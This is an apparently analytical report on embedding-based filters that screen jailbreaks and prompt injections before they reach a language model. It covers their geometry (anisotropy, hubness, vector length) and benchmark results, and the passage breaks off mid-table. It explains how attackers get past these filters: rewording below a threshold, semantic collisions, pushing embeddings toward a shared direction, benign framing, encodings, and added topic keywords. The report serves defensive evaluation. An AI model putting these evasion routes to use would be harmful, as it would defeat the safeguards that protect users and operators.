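# Adversarial Text That Looks Benign to Embedding-Based Filters

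## How an embedding filter judges a text

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model uses to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have nearby vectors. Search engines use this to find relevant documents even when they share few words with the query. Some developers also use embeddings to block requests that they don't want a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to serve. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are texts placed in the model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. An embedding filter turns each text into a vector before it reaches the model, then accepts or blocks the text based on that vector alone. The filter's benign region is the part of the embedding space whose texts it accepts, which can include texts written with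 malicious intent.

Such filters are popular mostly because they are fast and need little compute. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflex-Guard* that their filter takes 37.6 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta that runs a full language model over every prompt. Embeddings are also used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using documents fetched from a store, usually by embedding similarity. Researchers have studied the weakness more closely in RAG than in safety filters.

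### From a text to one vector

EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, turns text into vectors in a fairly typical way (Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma*, 2025). It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 24-layer transformer, the type of neural network underlying current language models, then gives each token a list of 768 numbers. A token's numbers depend on the tokens before and after it, so "charge" gets different numbers in a text about batteries than in a text about a trial.

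At this point there is still one vector per token. Pooling combines them into one vector for the whole text. EmbeddingGemma uses mean pooling, which averages the token vectors, and then applies two further linear steps to produce a final vector of 768 numbers, whatever the text's length. Other models use the vector of the first or last token, or an average with learned weights.

The distances mean something only because of training. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that nearly all current models use contrastive learning. The developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or the title and body of a web page, and adjust the model until the members of a pair get closer vectors than unrelated texts. Which texts end up close therefore depends on the pairs the developers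 chose. Most of those pairs record a shared subject or relevance to a query, and few record whether the writer means harm.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In the cosine similarity formula, the numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors with the same direction score 1, and perpendicular vectors score 0. Many systems first rescale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is just the numerator.

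### Three filter designs

The simplest design compares each new text with a store of known attacks. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) embedded 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and kept the vectors. Their filter computes the cosine similarity between a new prompt and every stored one, and blocks the prompt if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. They chose a threshold of 0.66 to target a false positive rate (the share of benign texts wrongly blocked) of about 1%.

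Suppose the filter's cosine similarity threshold is 0.80. It blocks a prompt that scores 0.82 against the closest stored attack. The sender rewords the prompt, its highest score drops to 0.77, and it passes. The two versions lie about 35 and 40 degrees from the stored attack, but a human reader might see no difference in what they ask for. The operator could catch the rewording by lowering the threshold to 0.75, but the filter would then also block every benign text that scores between 0.75 and 0.80. The filter treats everything outside the neighbourhoods of the stored attacks as benign, including regions of the embedding space where no text has yet been placed.

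The second design compares a text with the centre of a class instead of with single examples. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, sort harmful texts into clusters, do the same with benign ones, and keep only the centre of each cluster. For a new text they take the distance d_h to the nearest harmful centre and the distance d_b to the nearest benign one (distance here being 1 minus the cosine similarity) and combine them:

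harm score = e^(−d_h/T) / (e^(−d_h/T) + e^(−d_b/T))

A text equally far from both scores 0.5. The constant T sets how sharply the score moves away from 0.5 as one distance falls below the other. The filter again blocks texts that score above a threshold. Before scoring any text, Qiu and Li retrain the embedding model on texts with safety labels to move the two classes apart.

One variant of this design uses only benign examples. The filter in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) learns from about 40,000 safe texts and flags whatever deviates from them. The simplest version of this variant measures a text's distance from the average safe embedding. The paper's full system instead checks where the text lies relative to its nearest safe neighbours, using three embedding models at once. This filter flags an unfamiliar text by default, whereas one that compares texts with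 stored attacks would let it through.

The third design trains a classifier on labeled embeddings. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) embedded 467,057 prompts with three models, which produce vectors of 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers, and trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the data. Logistic regression, the easiest to follow, multiplies each number in the embedding x by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b to get z = w · x + b, and converts z into a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The boundary between accepted and blocked texts is therefore a plane in many dimensions. Classifiers built from decision trees can have more irregular boundaries. Ahmed and colleagues block a text by default when p reaches 0.25. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) compared stores with classifiers in *Improved Large Language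 Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, and the classifiers performed somewhat better.

### What counts as an evasion

The rewording that scored 0.77 got past the filter, but the evasion succeeds only if the model or person reading the text also recovers its malicious meaning and no other check stops it.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A jumble of words may land squarely in the benign region and mean nothing to anyone. A perfectly clear text may pass the filter and then run into the language model's own refusal, a human moderator or a second filter. One common second filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens the probability p_i, in view of the tokens before it, then

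perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

If a language model assigns every token in a text a probability of one in twenty, the text has a perplexity of 20. Garbled text has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can block any text whose perplexity exceeds a set limit.

Studies vary in how many of the conditions they test. Ayub and Majumdar measured only how the detector classified each text. Alanova and colleagues also sent the prompts that passed their filter to three language models and counted how many got a harmful answer, which is much closer to what an operator wants to know.

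It may seem odd that filter and reader can disagree, given that both start from the same text. But the reader has the whole sequence of words and the filter has one vector, and much gets lost in between. Pooling accounts for some of the loss. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, consider k sentences whose embeddings have length 1 and a text embedding that is simply their rescaled average. If D is the average cosine distance between the sentences, they prove that the average cosine similarity between the whole text and its sentences is

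√(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

When all the sentences have the same embedding, D is 0 and the similarity is 1. Two sentences with perpendicular embeddings give a similarity of √0.5, about 0.71. This is below the threshold of 0.80 from the example above, so the filter would accept the two-sentence text even if its store consisted of one of those sentences, word for word. A reader would have no trouble with either sentence. The formula is an idealisation, because real models encode a text as a whole instead of averaging sentence embeddings. Gao and colleagues tested it with an ordinary embedding model on groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. The predicted relation held as a strong tendency, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the sentences' diversity and their distance from the whole.

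Another part of the loss comes from encoding each text separately, which is done for speed. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a model that reads two sentences together, and about five seconds with one vector per sentence. In a test on judging whether two arguments make the same point, the separate vectors scored about seven points lower on topics absent from the training data than the model that could compare the two texts word by word. An embedding filter also encodes texts separately, so it never compares a new prompt with a known attack word by word.

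The filter and the language model behind it are usually different models with different abilities. Ahmed and colleagues note that encoded text looks much like benign content to their embedding model, so their pipeline decodes what it can before embedding. The language model may well be able to interpret the encoded version. Many embedding models also suffer from anisotropy, which means their vectors crowd around one direction and make even unrelated texts look similar.

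### What the attacker knows and does

A white-box attacker has the attacked model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can use them to calculate how a change in the text would move the vector. A black-box attacker does not have the weights and must either learn from what the system returns or craft a text against another model and hope that it also works on the attacked one, which is called transfer.

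An attacker can know part of an embedding filter without knowing the rest. Anyone can download two of the three embedding models that Ayub and Majumdar used. An attacker who guesses which open model a filter uses can get that model's weights, but may not have the filter's store of attacks, classifier or threshold.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the text to pass it as well, so testing a defence only against attackers who don't know it exists is a fairly weak test. Galinkin and Sablotny cite 2022 work by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that adapted attacks had broken every defence tested against them so far. They add that nobody had done an equally thorough analysis for language models.

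An ordinary adversarial example changes an input slightly and keeps its meaning, but gets a different output. The rewording at 0.77 is one example. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) described the inverse, a semantic collision, in which a model judges two texts with unrelated meanings to be similar. Song and colleagues assumed full white-box access and left the black-box case to later work. Some of their collisions were gibberish that a perplexity filter would catch, but others passed such a filter.

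The kind of adversarial text an attacker needs depends on the filter's design. If the filter compares texts with a store of known attacks, the attacker only has to move the text's embedding away from all of them, in any direction. A filter built only from safe texts requires more of the attacker, because the malicious text's embedding must be close to those of the safe texts, which means a collision or something very near it.

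### Detectors that are easy to confuse with embedding filters

A fine-tuned text classifier also turns a text into numbers before judging it, but its developers train the whole network to make the safety decision, whereas an embedding filter applies a comparatively simple rule to a finished vector. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025 in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters, is a fine-tuned classifier. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), such classifiers handle paraphrase better than fixed rules do, but they wrongly block many legitimate questions about attacks. Qiu and Li's filter is a borderline case because they retrain the embedding model on safety labels. This report counts it as an embedding filter, since its verdict depends only on where the vector lies.

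Probes use a language model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and benign prompts become separable in the early layers. When a probe uses the activations of the same model that will answer the prompt, filtering and answering no longer depend on two models with different abilities. This removes one source of disagreement between them, though presumably not all.

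*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) takes activations from the second-to-last layer of a guard model, averages them over the tokens, and measures how far the result lies from the averages for safe and unsafe training texts, adjusting for how widely the training data spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). A text far from both averages counts as unfamiliar, but not necessarily harmful. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) treats guard model outputs, distances between activations, and perplexity as separate signals. This seems right, because an attack's success against one kind of detector is at most weak evidence that it would work against another.

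### Scores and thresholds

Researchers often rate a detector by its AUC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random malicious text above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An operator, however, has to pick one threshold, and usually one that blocks very few legitimate users. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million benign prompts a day blocks 10,000 of them. Ganguly and colleagues therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful texts. Alanova and colleagues instead hold the false positive rate to 1% and report the share of attacks caught. In one of their English tests, a detector with an AUC of 0.83 caught only about a quarter of the attacks at that rate.

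## Why texts with different meanings can share a region

An embedding can't preserve all the information in a long text, because there are far more possible texts than possible embeddings. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens (2^15) and its embeddings consist of 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits. That allows 2^24,576 different embeddings. Each token of a text adds 15 bits, so there are 2^24,585 texts of 1,639 tokens, and at least two of them must have exactly the same embedding. If the operator saves memory by keeping only 8 bits per number, 410 tokens are enough to guarantee that two texts share an embedding.

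This count doesn't show that typical prompts share vectors, because nearly all of the texts counted are gibberish and most prompts are much shorter. A 100-token prompt carries at most 1,500 bits, which fit in the vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, in which a token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, almost surely gives any two different prompts different vectors at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons in six language models, which found no two prompts with the same vector. The proof doesn't cover models like EmbeddingGemma, in which a token's numbers also depend on later tokens, and rounding the numbers to fewer bits can still give different prompts the same vector.

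The vector of a short prompt may preserve nearly all of the prompt's information, but a filter can still confuse two prompts because it uses only the angle between their vectors. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.80, every vector within 37 degrees of a stored one counts as a match. The filter's mistakes therefore depend on which texts fall within 37 degrees of each other, and hardly at all on exact collisions.

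### An embedding as a fuzzy hash

Developers want texts with similar meanings to have nearby vectors. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this aim is itself a security weakness. The paper studies semantic caches, which save computation by reusing a language model's answers. The cache stores each question's embedding with its answer. When a new question's embedding is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer without running the language model.

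The stored embedding is a key for looking up the answer. Programmers often compute keys with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a fixed-length code. A collision occurs when two inputs produce the same code. Cryptographers make collisions hard to find by giving their hash functions an avalanche effect, meaning that a tiny change in the input changes the output drastically and unpredictably. In a strict version of this requirement, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with a probability of 50%.

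An embedding used for semantic caching has to give similar texts nearby vectors. Otherwise the cache would almost never match requests like "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my password, how do I change it?" Zhang and colleagues call this property locality, and they compare an embedding used as a cache key to a fuzzy hash, which treats similar inputs as the same. A looser threshold produces more matches and saves more computation, but it also makes false matches easier to cause. They consider this trade-off between locality and collision resistance inherent in semantic caching.

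They add a lower bound on false matches. Let h be the probability that a random question matches a given stored one, and g the probability that the stored answer would be right for a random question. Then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − g/h

If the answer is right for 2% of questions (g) but 5% of questions match (h), at least 60% of the matches are wrong. The proof assumes only that correct matches can't be more common than questions for which the answer is right. When h is smaller than g, the bound is negative and therefore useless.

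The bound holds for any matching rule, including those that don't use embeddings, so it can't show that embeddings are especially unsafe. The claim of an inherent conflict also seems a little too strong. An ideal embedding model would place paraphrases close together and everything else far apart, and a cache built on it would have locality without harmful collisions. Locality does rule out the avalanche effect, which matters mostly for how an attacker searches. Every hash function with a fixed output length has collisions too, and a good one is secure only because nobody can find them. If changing one word raises a text's cosine similarity to the target from 0.41 to 0.43, the attacker knows the change helped and can build on it, which isn't possible with a cryptographic hash.

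The analogy fails in one respect. A hash function sorts inputs into separate buckets, whereas two texts can both match a stored text at a threshold of 0.80 and have a cosine similarity of only 0.28 with each other, because they lie 37 degrees away from it on opposite sides. (Some caches do sort embeddings into buckets, and Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about them.)

An attacker trying to get past a filter built from safe texts also needs a false match. Zhang and colleagues went on to cause such matches in caches.

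### Crowding around one direction

Many models also spread their vectors very unevenly over the available space, which the argument so far has not assumed. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. If the vectors of unrelated texts pointed in random directions, a similarity of 0.36 would be about ten standard deviations above the average and would practically never occur.

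*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used five models to compare different English Wikipedia entries with each other, and each entry with a simplified version of itself. The lowest average similarity across the models was 0.36.

| Embedding model | Two different entries | An entry and its simplified version |
|---|---|---|
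| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, mean pooling | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B is a general language model, not a dedicated embedding model, so its 0.81 may not be typical of what filters use.

The middle column gives the average similarity between pairs of texts. This is easy to confuse with the similarity of single texts to the average embedding, which Liang and colleagues also report and which is higher. A separate measurement confirms that the column refers to pairs. When all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine similarity over all pairs equals the squared length of the average embedding. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and got a length of 0.59 for nomic-embed-text-v1.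 Squaring that gives 0.35, close to the 0.36 in the table.

Ren and colleagues describe each text's embedding as the sum of a shared vector and a part specific to that text. The shared vector hardly changes with the language of the texts. In the five models they examined most closely, its length ranged from 0.19 for MiniLM-L6 to 0.85 for e5-large-instruct, which corresponds to average similarities of 0.04 and 0.72. Strong anisotropy is therefore not inevitable, but it is hard to say how common it is because they deliberately added models with long shared vectors to their full set of 38. Sun and Liang worked on both papers, so the two aren't independent. But a separate team, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), also found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that random texts had high similarities in an E5 model and low ones in MiniLM.

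*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Mu and Viswanath observed anisotropy in word vectors in 2018. The vectors share a dominant direction that reflects how frequent words are more than what they mean. The paper also finds anisotropy in the token vectors of recent large language models. By its measure, GPT-OSS-120B has the most of the six models tested, about 60 times as much as the second-highest.

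In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random words from each score before interpreting it. If that average is 0.99, two words can have a very high score and still be less alike than usual. A filter's threshold should likewise take into account the average similarity of unrelated texts in its embedding model. Alanova and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.66 for their model. The same threshold would probably block nearly every text on e5-base-v2, where even unrelated Wikipedia entries average 0.69.

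Crowded vectors can still hold information about meaning. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few of the numbers in a token's vector dominate the cosine similarity, so the rest may differ a lot without changing the score much. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) sorts word vectors from three language models into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average, which spreads the vectors much more evenly. Both papers studied single words or tokens, but vectors for whole texts seem likely to keep information about meaning too, because the models in the table still separate an entry's simplified version from other entries.

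### A worked example

Let m be the shared direction and s the direction of a text's own meaning. Both have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Suppose every text has the embedding

0.837m + 0.548s

The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the embedding also has length 1. If two texts are unrelated, their meaning directions are perpendicular and only the shared parts contribute to the cosine similarity, which is 0.837² = 0.70. This is about what Liang and colleagues measured for e5-base-v2 and sentence-t5-base. Two texts with the same s have a similarity of 1, so similarities for texts ranging from unrelated to identical in meaning all fall between 0.70 and 1.

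Now suppose an edit moves one text to

0.95m + 0.312s

The text's similarity to every unrelated text rises from 0.70 to 0.95 × 0.837 = 0.795. Its similarity to its earlier version is 0.795 + 0.312 × 0.548 = 0.966. The meaning component is shorter but still points in the same direction.

The effect of the edit depends on the filter's design. Suppose a filter compares texts with class centres, and the harmful centre has the same s as the text while the benign centre has an unrelated one. The edit increases the text's distance from the harmful centre from 0 to 0.034 and reduces its distance from the benign centre from 0.30 to 0.205. With T set to 0.1 in the harm score formula from Qiu and Li's filter, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.85, which is below a blocking threshold of 0.90. If the text moved all the way to m, it would be equally far from both centres and score 0.5.

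A filter that measures the distance from the average safe text does worse. Averaging many unrelated safe texts mostly cancels out their meaning components, so the average points along m. An ordinary safe text has a similarity of 0.837 to that average, while the edited malicious text has 0.95, so the filter rates the malicious text as more typical of safe texts than an ordinary safe text is.

The same edit would not help against a filter that compares text with a store of known attacks, and it could make detection more likely. If the store contains the original malicious text, the edited version still scores 0.966 against it and is now also closer to all the unrelated attacks.

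Moving a text all the way to m gives it a similarity of 0.837 to every other text, so an attacker who needs 0.90 to some safe text must also change s. Because the whole effect comes from the shared direction, an obvious defence to try is subtracting the average embedding from every text's embedding (mean-centring).

### Hubs

The edited text in the example is closer to every unrelated text than those texts are to each other. Such texts also occur naturally in real collections. This is called hubness, the tendency of a few vectors to be close to unusually many others. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) measured it by listing each text's ten nearest neighbours and counting how many lists each text appears in. The average count is always ten, but a few texts can appear in hundreds of lists while most appear in few or none.

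They summarised the imbalance by the skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few texts take more of the places. With four ready-made embedding models, skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 for posts from online newsgroups, but only about 2 for news articles and Yahoo Answers texts. All four models had trained on Yahoo Answers, which may explain the low value there, but their large training sets didn't prevent hubs among the newsgroup posts.

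Some of the hubs were texts with no meaning. The newsgroup collection contains 268 texts that are empty or contain only whitespace. In the embeddings that Nielsen and Hansen inspected, ten of these were each among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 texts, while 252 were not among the nearest neighbours of any text. Blank texts presumably have identical vectors, and a list of ten nearest neighbours has room for only ten of them.

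For embeddings of length 1, anisotropy probably explains more of the hubness than high dimension alone. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes hubness to high dimension, whatever the distribution of the data. But in Nielsen and Hansen's simulations, with random data in the highest dimension they tried, skewness fell from 11.62 to 0.37 when they rescaled every vector to length 1. The rescaled points lay evenly around their centre, so none was much closer to it than the others. Points near the centre of the data tend to become hubs, which fits the worked example, where a text becomes close to everything by moving towards the shared direction.

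The worked example exaggerates a hub's dominance because it gives all unrelated pairs the same similarity. Liang and colleagues report that these similarities have a standard deviation of 0.03 for e5-base-v2 and sentence-t5-base. If they follow a bell curve around 0.70 with that spread, about 800 in a million unrelated texts would score above 0.795 against a given text. The edited text would rank very high for almost any query, but in a large collection it would rarely come first.

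Research on hubs has mostly aimed to remove them, and *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that few people have asked whether hubs are always harmful. They probably are harmful in an embedding filter. If a stored attack were a hub, the filter would block innocent texts on many subjects. A hub among the stored safe texts would extend the benign region to unrelated texts, even if no attacker had tampered with the store.

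### Vector length

Some retrieval systems skip the division in the cosine formula and rank documents by the dot product alone:

u · v = ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

When similarity is scored by dot product, a vector's length matters as well as its direction. For a query vector of length 1, a document vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, while one of length 3 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2 and ranks higher. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that, in theory, a passage with a long enough vector would be retrieved for any query. This requires a positive cosine, since a longer vector makes a negative score even lower. In an anisotropic embedding space where unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0.70, practically every cosine is positive.

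In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments on search systems, models that compare embeddings by dot product were more vulnerable than models that use cosine similarity, and the crafted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary passages. Some models allowed their vectors to be stretched further than others did, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Rescaling every embedding to length 1 removes this weakness but doesn't change anisotropy.

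The same concern applies to a logistic regression classifier that uses embeddings without rescaling them. Suppose w · x is 2 for an embedding x and the constant b is −1, so that z is 1 and the probability of harm is 0.73. Halving the length of x without changing its direction lowers z to 0 and the probability to 0.50.

### From geometry to an actual text

The edit in the worked example changed a vector directly, but an attacker can only change words. Texts are discrete, so there may be no text whose embedding is 0.95m + 0.312s. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, there isn't always a token near the point they calculate, although they found usable candidates in their experiments. Ben-Tov and Sharif say that crafting their passages is computationally demanding, even with full access to the model. They also found that more anisotropic models tended to be easier to attack, but left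 open whether anisotropy was the cause.

Requiring the text to be fluent reduces the number of candidates further. Text with a perplexity of 20 has roughly 20 plausible options for each token, compared with the 32,768 in the vocabulary. That still leaves about 20^100, or 10^130, fluent texts of 100 tokens. An attacker can't tell from this count whether any of them lies in the right region or how long it would take to find one.

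The theory is weakest at accounting for intent. The worked example assumes that s stays fixed, but a real edit would usually change it. Also, s is only the model's representation of the meaning, learned mostly from pairs of texts about the same subject. A question about how to pick a certain lock may therefore have almost the same s as a question about which locks resist picking. An edit that barely moves the vector could still turn the first question into the second, leaving the attacker with a harmless question.

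## How well embedding filters work when nobody is trying to fool them

Benign and malicious texts overlap in embedding space even when nobody has designed them to. Researchers measure this overlap by running a filter on a fixed collection of texts that people have labeled benign or malicious. Many of the malicious texts are jailbreaks meant to get past a language model's safety training rather than an embedding filter. A filter will presumably do worse on text written to evade it, so these results are best treated as a rough upper limit on how well it would do against an attacker.

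### A large early test

In October 2024, Ayub and Majumdar presented what they believed was the first study of whether embeddings alone can reveal malicious prompts. Of their 467,057 prompts, 109,934 (23.5%) were malicious. Before they removed duplicates, about 97% of the prompts came from a single dataset, so the results mostly describe that dataset.

They first used three methods to reduce the vectors from three embedding models to two dimensions, then plotted the results. None of the plots showed a clear separation between the classes. This is weak evidence on its own, because reducing the vectors to two dimensions loses so much information. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, retained only 24% to 27% of the variation. Two classes can overlap in such a plot and still be easy to separate in 1,536 dimensions.

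The classifiers had all the dimensions to work with, and they struggled too. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.64, depending on the embedding model. The best result came from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using OpenAI's embeddings. It had an AUC of 0.764 and an F1 score of 0.867. F1 combines precision P (the share of blocked texts that are malicious) with recall R (the share of malicious texts that the filter blocks):

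F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best classifier's F1 of 0.867 may be no better than that of a filter that passes every prompt. Such a filter is right on 76.5% of this collection, and its F1 depends on which class counts as the target. If the target is the benign class, its precision is 0.765 and its recall is 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.867.

The paper doesn't state which class its scores refer to or how it averaged them. They can't refer to the malicious class alone, because a classifier that caught 87% of malicious prompts with a precision of 0.867 would wrongly block about 4% of benign ones and have an AUC of at least 0.83.

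Two readings fit the numbers better. Precision and recall may be averages over both classes, weighted by class size, with the AUC computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities. This reproduces the reported precision almost exactly and implies that the classifier wrongly blocked about 4% of benign prompts. Alternatively, the scores may refer to the benign class, which implies that it wrongly blocked 13%. Under both readings, the classifier missed about 44% of malicious prompts.

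The embedding filter's AUC of 0.764 was higher than those of four ready-made fine-tuned classifiers, which scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the same prompts, close to guessing. The collection or its labels may therefore be unusually hard, and 0.764 may be a poor guide to how other filters would do on other prompts.

### Where the test texts come from

Later studies report much higher scores. Qiu and Li retrain the embedding model on safety labels and reach AUCs of about 0.99 on two prompt collections. But in both cases the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and scores tend to drop when the test prompts come from a different one.

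Galinkin and Sablotny show how large the drop can be. They merged three collections into a set of 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and trained classifiers on 80% of the set. They then tested two random forests, one using Snowflake embeddings and the other NVE5, on held-out prompts and on two public collections.

| Test set | Snowflake: jailbreaks missed | Snowflake: benign blocked | NVE5: jailbreaks missed | NVE5: benign blocked |
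|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back prompts | 21.9% | 0.9% | 23.8% | 0.9% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 29.7% | 4.6% |

The Snowflake classifier misses 4% of the jailbreaks in one public collection, JailbreakHub, and 81% of those in another, ToxicChat. Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub more realistic, but it comes from the same research by Shen and colleagues as most of their training data, so the classifier may have seen some of the test prompts, or close copies, during training. ToxicChat has no such link to the training data. Only about 2% of its entries are jailbreaks, and many others are undesirable in different ways.

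On the held-out prompts, the best store of known examples missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and blocked 3.1% of benign prompts. It caught more jailbreaks than either random forest but was ranked lower because of its false alarms.

The store of 13,811 known attacks that Alanova and colleagues built also did worse on unfamiliar texts. On two English test sets consisting mainly of prompt injections and jailbreaks that follow common templates, its AUC was 0.993 and 0.829, and it caught 91.9% and 25.6% of the malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. On two other English sets, which contain a wide variety of harmful requests, its AUC was 0.618 and 0.615, and it caught 23.0% and 3.3% at the same false positive rate. Changing the embedding model didn't help with the hardest set, where the filter caught less than 4% with each of the three models they tried.

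One likely reason for such gaps is that a classifier can learn which dataset a text came from instead of whether it is malicious. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested this with classifiers that use a language model's internal activations rather than embeddings. One had an AUC of 0.997 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but only 0.912 when the researchers left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it. This shortcut doesn't seem specific to activations. If the malicious examples come from one forum and the benign ones from another, the two groups will differ in length, tone and formatting, and a classifier trained on embeddings can learn those differences too.

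### Added noise and a benign framing

Reflex-Guard, the fast filter from Ahmed and colleagues, has some of the highest scores of any embedding filter. Its best classifier has an AUC of 0.990 and catches 95.9% of harmful prompts. Logistic regression does almost as well. It has an AUC of 0.984, catches 94.7% of harmful prompts and, according to the paper, has a false positive rate of 5.4% at the default threshold of 0.25.

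The precision and recall given for logistic regression imply a false positive rate of about 6.7%, but there are reasons to be careful with the paper's numbers. All 15,000 benign prompts came from one collection and all the harmful ones from others, so the classifiers could have done well just by telling the collections apart. The paper also describes a test set drawn from sources absent from the training data, with 56% of the prompts harmful, but the reported accuracy, precision and recall are most consistent with 51%, the share in the full dataset. The scores may therefore come from a random sample of the full dataset and not from unfamiliar sources.

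Ahmed and colleagues also compared ways of altering a harmful prompt. Their best classifier caught all 60 prompts that had meaningless noise added at the end, giving them an average harm probability of 0.79. It caught none of another 60 in which the harmful request was placed inside a benign-looking framing, giving those an average of 0.05.

Their explanation is that the harmful request still dominates the embedding when the rest is noise, whereas a benign framing changes what the whole text appears to be about. This fits how pooling works, since a short suffix contributes only a small part of the average over all tokens. The evidence is indirect, though, because they report the classifier's probabilities and not how far the embeddings moved. Attackers also design this kind of noise to change a language model's answer, so its failure to move an embedding is weak evidence that text designed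 to move one would fail too.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested 100 encoded harmful prompts. The classifier caught all of them when the pipeline decoded them first, but only 7% when it didn't. Decoding largely solves the problem of encodings the operator expects, but it doesn't help against framing.

For the framed prompts, they suggest lowering the threshold to 0.03. They report that this catches all 60 without blocking any of 2,000 benign prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. This contradicts the rest of the paper. If no benign prompt scored above 0.03, none would score above the default threshold of 0.25, and the classifier's precision there would be 100% instead of the reported 95.2%. We therefore don't know how often the lower threshold would block benign prompts.

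### Added keywords and a change of language

Some operators use embedding filters to keep a chatbot on its subject. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) studies filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export control, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country. Each filter should accept questions on this subject and refuse everything else, including dangerous requests, so its benign region is meant to be small.

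The training set contained only 86 on-topic questions and 86 others. One filter was a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the plane that separates the two classes with the widest margin. The other was a centroid filter, which rejects any query too far from the average embedding of the 86 on-topic questions.

Each of 336 off-topic queries was prefixed with one to five export-control terms. The terms were drawn at random from a specialist vocabulary, without searching for ones that worked especially well. The percentages below are the shares of these queries that each filter still refused.

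| Embedding model | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 89% | 57% | 78% | 20% |
| bert-base-japanese | 96% | 64% | 71% | 58% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% | 68% | 55% | 9% |
| bge-m3 | 97% | 70% | 71% | 29% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% | 99% | 100% |

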